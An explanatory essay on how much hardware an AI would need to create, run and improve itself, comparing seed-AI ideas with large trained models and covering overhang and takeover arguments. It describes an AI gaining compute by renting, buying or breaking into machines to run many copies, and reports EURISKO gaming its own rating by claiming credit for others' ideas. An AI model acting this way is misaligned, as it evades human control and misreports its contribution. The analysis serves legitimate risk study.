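# Could an AI start from minimal hardware? Small self-improving programs and large trained models

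## What an AI needs in order to exist, run and improve

People who study the risks of advanced AI have long asked how much computing hardware an AI would need before it could start gaining resources and ability largely by its own efforts. The answer affects who could build such a system and whether a government that watches large data centres would notice it. Early writers mostly imagined a compact program on a modest computer. The strongest systems today are very large trained models that run in data centres, and it is unclear how much of the earlier thinking applies to them.

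The older picture is called seed AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI*, said he had invented the term and defined it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code, the text that programmers write to instruct a computer. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, adds that the program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level only after many rounds of rewriting. All of a seed AI's abilities come from its source code. A person could read that code, find a slow or badly written part and fix it, and people hoped or feared that the program could do the same.

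Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work differently. A few hundred lines of code are enough to describe a model's structure, but its abilities are stored in billions of numbers that a computer worked out during training. Nobody can read these numbers the way they read code. An engineer could rewrite lost code fairly quickly, but a company that lost the numbers would have to repeat the training.

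### Creating, running and improving

Bootstrapping means getting from very few resources to many by using what one already has to acquire or build more. Applied to AI, the word blurs three hardware questions:

- What does it take to create the system?
- What does it take to run one copy of it?
- What does it take to make it better?

Creating, running and improving a seed AI all take roughly the same hardware. The programmer writes it on some computer, and it runs and edits itself there, so early writers had little reason to separate the three requirements. For a trained model, they can differ by a factor of many thousands. Meta released Llama 3 70B in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its numbers and run it. Creating it took a cluster, which is a large group of chips joined by very fast links so that they work as one machine, but a well-equipped desktop can run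 it. Improving it by rewriting the software around it takes almost no hardware, while training a better successor from scratch takes a cluster again.

Conversely, a program that solves problems by trying every possible answer may be only a page long and take almost no resources to create, yet need more computing power to run than exists on Earth. Because a system may pass one of these tests and fail another, the following sections treat the three separately.

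### What counts as minimal hardware

"Minimal hardware" here means hardware that one private person could own, from a gaming PC to a single server chip. A server with eight such chips is outside the definition.

In both cases the part that matters is the GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel and has its own fast memory, separate from the computer's ordinary memory. The top gaming model, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and draws 575 watts, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200 in September 2026, about two and a half times the list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general had risen 35% in three months.

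Rubin, NVIDIA's current server GPU, is at the other end of the range, with 288 GB of memory. Few private people could own one. NVIDIA describes the chip in groups of two and four and in racks of 72, and even older server chips are expensive. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts a server with eight H100s, which are two generations older, at about $350,000, or more than $40,000 per chip. A wealthy enthusiast or a small firm could still afford a single Rubin. Desktop machines that share one pool of memory between processor and GPU, such as NVIDIA's DGX Spark with 128 GB, fall in between.

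### Parameters, training and inference

A neural network is a very long sequence of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The weights are the values of those parameters after training, stored as a file. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

In training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text and has it predict each next token. The computer then works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, and makes all of those changes. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next.

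Engineers count the arithmetic for both in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two rules of thumb that researchers still use. Both are for a dense model, which is one that uses all of its parameters for every token:

- generating one token takes about 2 × N FLOP
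- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs the same forward pass plus a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the parameters and takes about twice as much computation, so the total is about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

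The rules are approximate, and they leave out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. This computation is small for the 1,024-token texts that Kaplan and colleagues used. By their formula, it equals the 2N term when the number of tokens is about twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). For a model with a width of 8,192, this happens at around 98,000 tokens. Current systems do handle texts that long, so 2N is an underestimate for long documents.

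Creating a large model takes far more computation than running it, as Llama 3 70B shows. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the 6ND rule to estimate that this training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common for training, so it would need 50 years even at that peak rate, which real training never sustains. An RTX 5090, at the roughly 420 trillion FLOP/s implied by Yuan and Long's figures, would need more than 450 years. Generating a token with the finished model takes only 140 billion FLOP, which either chip could do in well under a thousandth of a second at these rates.

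Training an older model looks more feasible. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was at the frontier in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A single Rubin could do that in about two and a half years if it never slowed down and had enough memory. Memory is a serious constraint because training has to store a correction for every parameter as well as the weights, and Adam, the usual method for applying the corrections, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. Kaplan and colleagues ran short of memory for this reason in 2020, so for models above one billion parameters they switched to a method that needs less.

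### How much memory the weights take

The size of the weight file depends on the number of parameters and on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each one. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits, which reduces the model's quality somewhat.

A model with 27 billion parameters therefore takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. One with a trillion parameters takes 2 TB and 500 GB respectively. A million lines of source code, a large program by most standards, come to 40 MB at forty characters per line, so a seed AI could have fitted on a CD. The 27-billion-parameter model is more than 300 times the size of that program even at 4 bits. This difference in size is probably the simplest way to see what changed between the seed AI picture and the present one.

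| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Do the 4-bit weights fit on an RTX 5090 (32 GB)? | On one Rubin (288 GB)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | yes | yes |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | yes | yes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | no, narrowly | yes |
| 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB | no | yes |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | no | no |

The table is a little optimistic, because a running model needs room for more than its weights. The main extra item is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to compute them again at each step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends on the model's design. By Patel and Singh's figures, at 128,000 tokens the cache of the older Llama 2 7B takes 69 GB, five times as much as the model's weights, while the cache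 of Llama 3 8B takes 17 GB, about the same as that model's weights.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, has estimated how large a model fits on a gaming card. It counts 0.54 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the ideal half byte, and adds 6.6 GB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the supporting software. The largest model that fits is then about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and about 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. Models that reason at length before answering need more cache, which Epoch AI puts at 15 GB for 20,000 tokens. This lowers the limit on the RTX 5090 to roughly 25 billion parameters. At the same 0.54 bytes per parameter, a single Rubin could hold at most around half a trillion parameters, with little room for cache. So minimal hardware, as defined above, can hold models from a few tens of billions of parameters to a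 few hundred billion.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Memory capacity determines whether the model fits, and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic units, mostly determines how fast the model runs. When a dense model serves a single user, the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token, and it uses each weight only once per read.

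On an RTX 5090, the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most 133 tokens per second. Each token requires reading all 13.5 GB of weights from memory, and the card's bandwidth is up to 1.8 TB per second, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. By the 2N rule, each token takes 54 billion FLOP, so the arithmetic units alone could manage nearly 7,800 tokens per second. At 133 tokens per second, they are idle more than 98% of the time.

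These are upper limits, and real systems fall short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user on four different NVIDIA GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its rated 300 GB per second, while the H100 reached only 27% of its rated 3,350 GB per second. On those numbers, the H100 has eleven times the L4's rated bandwidth but is less than four times as fast. This suggests that an expensive server chip running a single copy of a small model is worse value than its specifications imply.

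A machine can use its idle arithmetic capacity by working on several texts at once, because it can then read each weight once and apply it to all of them. Companies serve many customers cheaply this way. Yuan and Long calculate that an RTX 5090 would need about 117 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit. An AI on one card could in principle use the same method to run many copies of itself. But each copy needs its own cache, and with caches of the size that Epoch AI assumes, only two fit in memory beside the 27-billion-parameter model.

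If the weights do not fit on one GPU, one can split them across several, but the GPUs then have to exchange results for every token. Server GPUs have dedicated fast links for this, while gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 must use the slower general-purpose connection inside the PC. One can also keep part of the model in ordinary memory or on a disk. A good solid-state drive reads about 10 GB per second. At that speed, a dense trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would produce a token every 50 seconds, and a page of text would take most of a working day.

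### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Many of their layers contain a large set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

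The two rules of thumb still work if N counts only the parameters used for each token. *NITP* (2026), a paper on training methods, counts N this way for its own models. DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs about 74 billion FLOP per token, compared with 1.3 trillion for a dense model of the same total size, and its training took proportionally less compute. The memory requirement does not shrink, because the next token may need any of the experts and the machine has to keep them all in memory. Yuan and Long estimate that this takes about 400 GB at 4 bits. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore too big for a Rubin's memory, even though a gaming card could easily do the arithmetic.

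Companies serve such models from much larger machines than this implies. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 GPUs in its own service, according to Yuan and Long (who argue for a rival, memory-heavy type of chip, although the number does not depend on that argument). This is efficient because thousands of users give every expert enough work to keep its chip busy, which lowers the cost per token. One copy serving one user needs far less hardware than a commercial service uses.

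A single copy mainly needs a lot of memory. The memory can be fairly slow, because generating each token requires reading only the 37 billion parameters in use, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. For a while, ordinary customers could buy a desktop computer with enough memory to hold DeepSeek-R1, Apple's Mac Studio, which came with up to 512 GB. Its bandwidth would allow up to about 44 tokens per second. Apple withdrew the versions with more memory during the memory shortage of 2026, and Yuan and Long give the current maximum as 96 GB.

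## The view that a small program could be enough

The hardware requirements of today's models apply only to an AI that works the way those models do. Some researchers think that a far more efficient kind of program is possible but not yet written, and that one person could run it at home. This idea is as old as AI research. Its supporters disagree about how complicated the program would be and whether it would need to improve itself. Some were more cautious about hardware than people tend to remember.

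### Turing, Good and McCarthy

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He expected the program to be small. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed the education would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

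Turing also estimated that a machine with about 10⁹ bits (125 MB) of storage could pass for a person in a typed conversation. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up more than a hundred times as much. He thought existing computers were probably fast enough, and was more worried about the labour of programming them. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill the storage by hand. He proposed the child machine as a way to avoid this.

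For language models, at least, Turing was right that the starting program could be short, but he underestimated how much the education would add. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama 3 70B take up over a thousand times the storage he estimated.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected the machine to contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry working in parallel, rather than to be a small computer, and suggested that its parts might communicate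 by tiny short-range radios.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, made the boldest claim about hardware. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The fastest computer of 1977, the Cray-1, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s. An RTX 5090 is more than two million times faster, although the two figures use different number formats.

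McCarthy's reason was that if a computer needs far more calculation than a person to do a task equally well, its programmers don't yet understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, and McCarthy expected better-designed programs to play at a human level with much less computation. This had happened by 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4, a chess program running on a phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

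McCarthy's other example was the board game Go. He thought that Go programs played badly because they could not break a position into parts and analyse each one separately, as people do. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players without being programmed to analyse positions that way. It used neural networks that DeepMind had trained on many chips. The networks may have learned something like the mechanism McCarthy had in mind, but if so, learning it took a lot of computation.

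### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) combined Good's feedback loop with a program that works on its own code. The aim was recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. The AI would have to understand how its parts fit together. For example, it would need to know what a piece of code does, how that helps it recall a memory, and how recalling memories helps it think.

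Yudkowsky thought that an AI might become good at this fairly early. Humans have no natural sense for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. If programmers gave an AI something like eyesight for code, it might program better than they do while still being less intelligent overall. It would also work at a computer's speed and never get bored, so it could put much more effort into each small part of a program.

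Yudkowsky described the AI's development on several scales, because an AI could be far along one and barely started on another. Three of the scales have four stages each. The starting point is an optimising compiler, an ordinary tool that makes programs run faster without changing what they do.

| Stage | What the AI can do with code | How its improvements build on each other | Who does the improving |
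|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up code without changing the method | It applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Programmers, with the AI no more useful than a compiler |
| 2 | Replace one method with another that serves the same purpose | More computing power finds more improvements, but at exponentially rising cost | Programmers, with the AI improving a few components |
| 3 | Invent new methods and test them on simple measures | It always has minor improvements to make, but only programmers open up new kinds | Programmers supply the creativity and the AI does a good share of the work |
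| 4 | Invent a new mental process and fit it into the whole system | Some improvements make the AI smart enough to see new kinds | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but programmers still make more |

Even at the fourth stage, human programmers contribute more than the AI does. Yudkowsky called what follows open-ended self-improvement, when the AI no longer needs the programmers because each round of improvements reveals enough new ones for the next round. He compared this to a row of dominoes, because the effect of the first improvement depends mostly on how many others it sets off.

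A small change in how many further improvements each improvement makes possible can decide whether a program soon gets stuck or keeps going. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this, but a simple sum illustrates it. Suppose that each improvement makes possible *r* further improvements of the same size. If *r* is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them.

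Yudkowsky thought the accelerating growth of human knowledge was a poor guide to how a seed AI would behave, because human brains stay the same as culture grows, whereas a seed AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. He concluded that nobody knew where the threshold for open-ended self-improvement was or how fast progress would be beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him on the subject, doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else.

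### How much hardware Yudkowsky assumed

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky warned that developers of seed AI could not rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Human programmers would first have to build a working general intelligence, which he called a heroic feat, and self-improvement would only start to matter after that. This is close to the opposite of a common caricature of seed AI, in which a tiny, stupid program rewrites itself into a superintelligence on an old PC. He accepted that a mindless start is possible in theory, since evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence to begin with, but he could not see how to give such a system human moral values.

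He didn't think the program would be simple either. He blamed many of AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one elegant principle would explain intelligence as equations explain motion. In his view, a mind needs many specialised parts that depend on one another. A seed AI could begin with crude versions of those parts, but it would need the right set.

He estimated that a human brain might have millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a 2002 PC. His count, which treats each signal between neurons as one FLOP, also put the brain well ahead of any supercomputer at the time. He expected hardware to catch up, partly because computing power per dollar was doubling every eighteen months. He also thought that a project with an impressive early result might attract enough money to buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power, which would be a kind of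 bootstrapping funded by investors.

In December 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a planned supercomputer that would do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that any decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to run on such a machine. He thought the real problem would come if programmers needed hardware like that to get the seed to the point of rewriting its own code, or even to develop the design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he assumed a moderately well-funded project, which would have far more resources than a hobbyist with a PC.

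Hardware has improved a great deal since then. One Rubin chip does four times as many operations per second as IBM planned for Blue Gene, although at lower precision. So even if a seed AI needed the supercomputer Yudkowsky had in mind in 1999, a wealthy enthusiast could now buy something comparable.

### Programs that ran out of steam

The oldest objection to seed AI is that people have already tried it. The best-known attempt is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s and early 1980s. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It stored each heuristic in a form it could edit, so it could apply its heuristics to one another and produce new ones. It ran on the workstations of the time, so it was a self-improving program on fairly modest hardware.

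EURISKO did well at first. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval war game set in space, and won the national tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. He gave the program 40% of the credit and himself 60%, since he had regularly gone through its results and removed the bad ones. When he didn't, it tended to go wrong. For example, one heuristic got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. After a while EURISKO stopped finding much that was new, as had AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

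J. Storrs Hall noted in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that, after half a century of failed attempts, people in the field had come to call the belief in indefinite self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". The failures have a common explanation. A program with a fixed method of searching finds the easy improvements first. These make it faster or tidier but no better at searching, so it can't find the harder ones. In the sum above, this means *r* is below 1.

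Yudkowsky's account of stages predicts that a program at EURISKO's early stage will run out of improvements, so on his account its failure is little evidence about a system that starts out with real intelligence. He also thought that other researchers gave up on Lenat's ideas too quickly. EURISKO's source code was not public and its design was too complicated to copy in an afternoon, so he guessed that they treated it as a failed theory instead of reusing parts of it.

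The reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test. Its defenders can say that any program that gets stuck was below the threshold, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew where the threshold was. The reply also gives up much of what made seed AI seem to need little hardware. If self-improvement works only once a system is already intelligent, the important question is how much hardware it takes to build and run that first system, which seed AI theory barely addresses.

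### The hardware overhang

If someone does find an efficient program, how much it can do will depend on how many computers are already available. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined this in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If computing power is the last thing missing, the first human-level AI will barely run on the best machine of its day, and copies will appear only as fast as people build more machines. If software is the last thing missing, there will already be much more computing power than the AI needs, a situation now called a hardware overhang.

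The arithmetic is simple:

number of copies = computing power the AI can get ÷ computing power needed per copy

If the world has a million suitable GPUs and the program needs only one, there can be a million copies as soon as it gains access to the rest, or fewer copies that think faster. This hardware overhang grows while people search for the software, because factories keep making chips, so a late discovery would have more sudden effects than an early one.

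The overhang makes bootstrapping plausible for an AI on minimal hardware. One copy on one gaming PC may not be able to do much. But if every other gaming PC could also run a copy, each machine the AI rents, buys or breaks into would add another copy to share the work.

The argument works only if the AI can get chips, and in 2026 most of them are already in use. TechSpot found a 35% rise in graphics card prices, which suggests that few are idle, so a new AI would have to outbid the current users or steal from them. It might still be able to outbid them if it earned much more per chip than a language model does.

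The other difficulty is that language models leave little overhang. Developers have found that these models improve with more computing power, so they put new chips to work about as fast as they can buy them. A large overhang today would require somebody to find a method that needs far less computing power than language models do.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks such a method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. He thinks developers make up for this with enormous computing power and engineering work, and that language models will never do what capable people do on their own. His test is whether an AI could start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

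His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is roughly one learning algorithm that starts with random settings and is repeated in about 100 million similar units. Other researchers may disagree about the cortex, but the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. That design has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which mattered on the savannah.

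From this he draws some striking numbers, partly with the help of his own estimates of how much computation the brain does:

- A human-level AI would run at human speed on about one gaming GPU, and training it from scratch would take similar hardware.
- Training would use a thousand times less computing power than language models did in 2022, and might take a couple of weeks.
- Once the new method was clearly relevant to human-level AI, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence.

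The first two are roughly consistent with each other. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that would take an RTX 5090 about ten weeks at its peak rate, or a single Rubin about a week. Minimal hardware, as defined earlier, could therefore do that much computation.

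Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the research needed to reach superintelligence after the new method can do something that language models can't. He expects that getting to that point will be hard and will take most of the work, so he does not think that one clever person could go from nothing to superintelligence in a few years. By comparison, he says, *AI 2027* forecast that language models would need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

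He gives two reasons for the low number. The first is that a brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so whatever could stop it from becoming superhuman would probably have stopped it much earlier. He compares such an AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and went quickly from skilled human level to far beyond it. Language models, by contrast, start by imitating human text, so they become useful early but then have trouble getting past what people already know. The second reason is that he can't think of a bottleneck that would appear only after the AI became impressive and then take hundreds of person-years to overcome.

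However, the AlphaZero comparison doesn't support his case on hardware, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games that AlphaZero learned from. Board games also have exact rules, so a program can play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. It is unclear what would provide similar feedback for an AI that has to learn about business or biology.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind needs a complicated set of specialised parts, while Byrnes thinks the central part is fairly simple. Unlike Yudkowsky's, Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He agrees that an AI could eventually improve itself, but he expects any AI good enough at research to do so would already be far better than people at most other things.

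The argument from the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible and that its design can be compact, but a compact design isn't necessarily simple. Yudkowsky, who used the same argument in 2002, put the genome at 750 MB, which is as much text as 19 million lines of code. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but the rest could still hold a very complicated design.

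The genome also limits only the length of the program, not the amount of computation it needs, and a brain with roughly a hundred trillion connections is not minimal hardware. The claim about a single gaming GPU therefore depends on Byrnes's separate estimates of the brain's computation. One could accept his whole argument about the genome and still expect the resulting AI to need a data centre.

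### Would someone have found it already?

One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and would have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after people could have invented them. He gives a few examples of ones that did, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Wheeled suitcases are not a very convincing example, since hardly anyone was working on them.

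His better example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. A proof would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. Byrnes argued that even billions of dollars of investment might not have produced a proof, and that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

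The example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independent checking programs and certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

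This supports part of what Byrnes said. Very able people failed to find the proof for 167 years, but that did not mean there was none to find. Experts also had little idea how close it was. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. If people can be this wrong about a precisely stated problem, they could easily be wrong about an undiscovered learning algorithm.

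The analogy is weaker on simplicity. The original proof was 17 million lines long. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The reduction is less dramatic than it sounds, because Alpöge had made no effort to be brief. He said that most of the original was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even so, a 76,000-line proof is too long to count as an elegant idea that everyone had overlooked. Mathematicians have had the proof for only a couple of weeks, so they may still find a short version.

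The strongest point against Byrnes's case is that an employee of a leading AI company found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with a large language model. Byrnes's imagined critic said that billions of dollars would solve the problem, and they more or less did, although the companies spent the money on AI in general. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, is a possible counterexample. He has a 900-page draft of a different proof, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready.

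### Would language models get there first?

Even if the algorithm exists, language models might reach superintelligence before anyone finds it, or they might find it themselves. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, but he chose not to argue the point and said everyone would find out fairly soon.

The Riemann proof is some evidence against Byrnes, who described existing human knowledge as a natural ceiling for systems that learn by imitating text. Language models have now passed that ceiling, at least in mathematics, since no human knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the early work, but Claude outpaced him towards the end. Tao had said, in an interview that Williams quotes, that people valued such problems because solving them would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

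The implications outside mathematics are less clear. Williams raises the possibility that the same models will keep struggling to plan a wedding. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result, but nobody can check a business plan that way. Byrnes's test was running a company, and we can infer little about that from the proof.

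He also doubted that language models would discover the new algorithm, and expected them to remain useful tools for researchers, like search engines and programming libraries. That now looks like an underestimate, especially given his own assumptions. If the algorithm trains on one gaming GPU in a couple of weeks, testing an idea for it takes very little compute, and a company with hundreds of thousands of GPUs could have AI systems try a huge number of ideas. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything that one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

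In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who often writes about AI, responded to people who say that AI needs a new paradigm and that the danger must therefore be far off. He estimated how long a new paradigm would take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *T* / (*T* + *t*), so there is a 25% chance that the wait is at most a third of *T*. The transformer, the design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years.

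These estimates depend heavily on which advance one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, and starting there would put the 25% point about twenty years away. His estimates are still useful as a reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades off. Byrnes's guess is similar, at 5 to 25 years from 2025.

Alexander's other argument, which matters more for hardware, is that a leading company could almost immediately give a whole cluster to a new method it believed in. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to build up the computing power, which they now have. He also expects these companies to ignore new methods while language models keep improving, and then to try every available proposal once progress stops. On this account, the first powerful AI of a new kind would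 start in a data centre, even if it could have run on a gaming PC.

Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that researchers who play with toy models and publish their results and code online are doing the important work, and that one of them could reach superintelligence before the method attracted much attention. Which of the two is right depends partly on how little hardware the method needs. If a promising version only works on thousands of chips, the large companies will get there first, but if it works on one, anyone who reads the right paper could try it. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method became known. A company that found it first would then keep its head start only while the method stayed secret.

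## The view that ability requires large models and large clusters

Byrnes and Alexander disagree about who would find a better method first, but both think that a single new method could make an enormous difference. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this in a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which is collected with some later posts in their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's argument was about where ability comes from, and it became an argument about hardware only later, when researchers learned how much computation it takes to train a capable model.

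### Hanson: content matters more than architecture

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret, uses its better tools to build even better ones, and reveals itself once it is efficient enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that if UberTool sounds implausible, so does a small AI project that does the same thing with software.

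The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before anyone else had them. But the team never became dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. He thought a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

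Hanson thought minds were similar, and he drew on Lenat, the creator of EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that architecture, meaning a program's basic design, was overrated, and that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He hoped that Cyc, once it had enough hand-entered knowledge, would be able to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this plausible and pointed out that if architecture is overrated, a new architecture is less likely to cause a sudden leap.

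In a 2010 post, Robin Hanson compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there have organised themselves, but nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that makes all the others obsolete. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later version of this idea, in which intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and most of the value is in the more specific ones.

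Finally, Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and he emphasized leaks, which let rivals copy its ideas. Farmers and factory owners could copy one another, so no single group took over the world. A small AI project would therefore have to collect its thousands of insights faster than everyone else combined, while rivals copied whatever they could see.

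### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because better software left the team with the same brains. He compared an AI that redesigns its own thinking to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on whether each neutron leads to 0.9994 or 1.0006 further neutrons. Using the sum from the previous section, an initial gain of 1 grows to about 1,700 in the first case and without limit in the second. If AI is like this, a long record of projects that fizzled out is little evidence about what the next one will do.

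He criticized Cyc much more harshly. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random label to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would have almost nothing left, because its "knowledge" was mostly labels that meant something only to the people reading them. He added that someone could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without teaching it any geography. Hanson replied that a person would also fail if somebody scrambled every word they heard and spoke.

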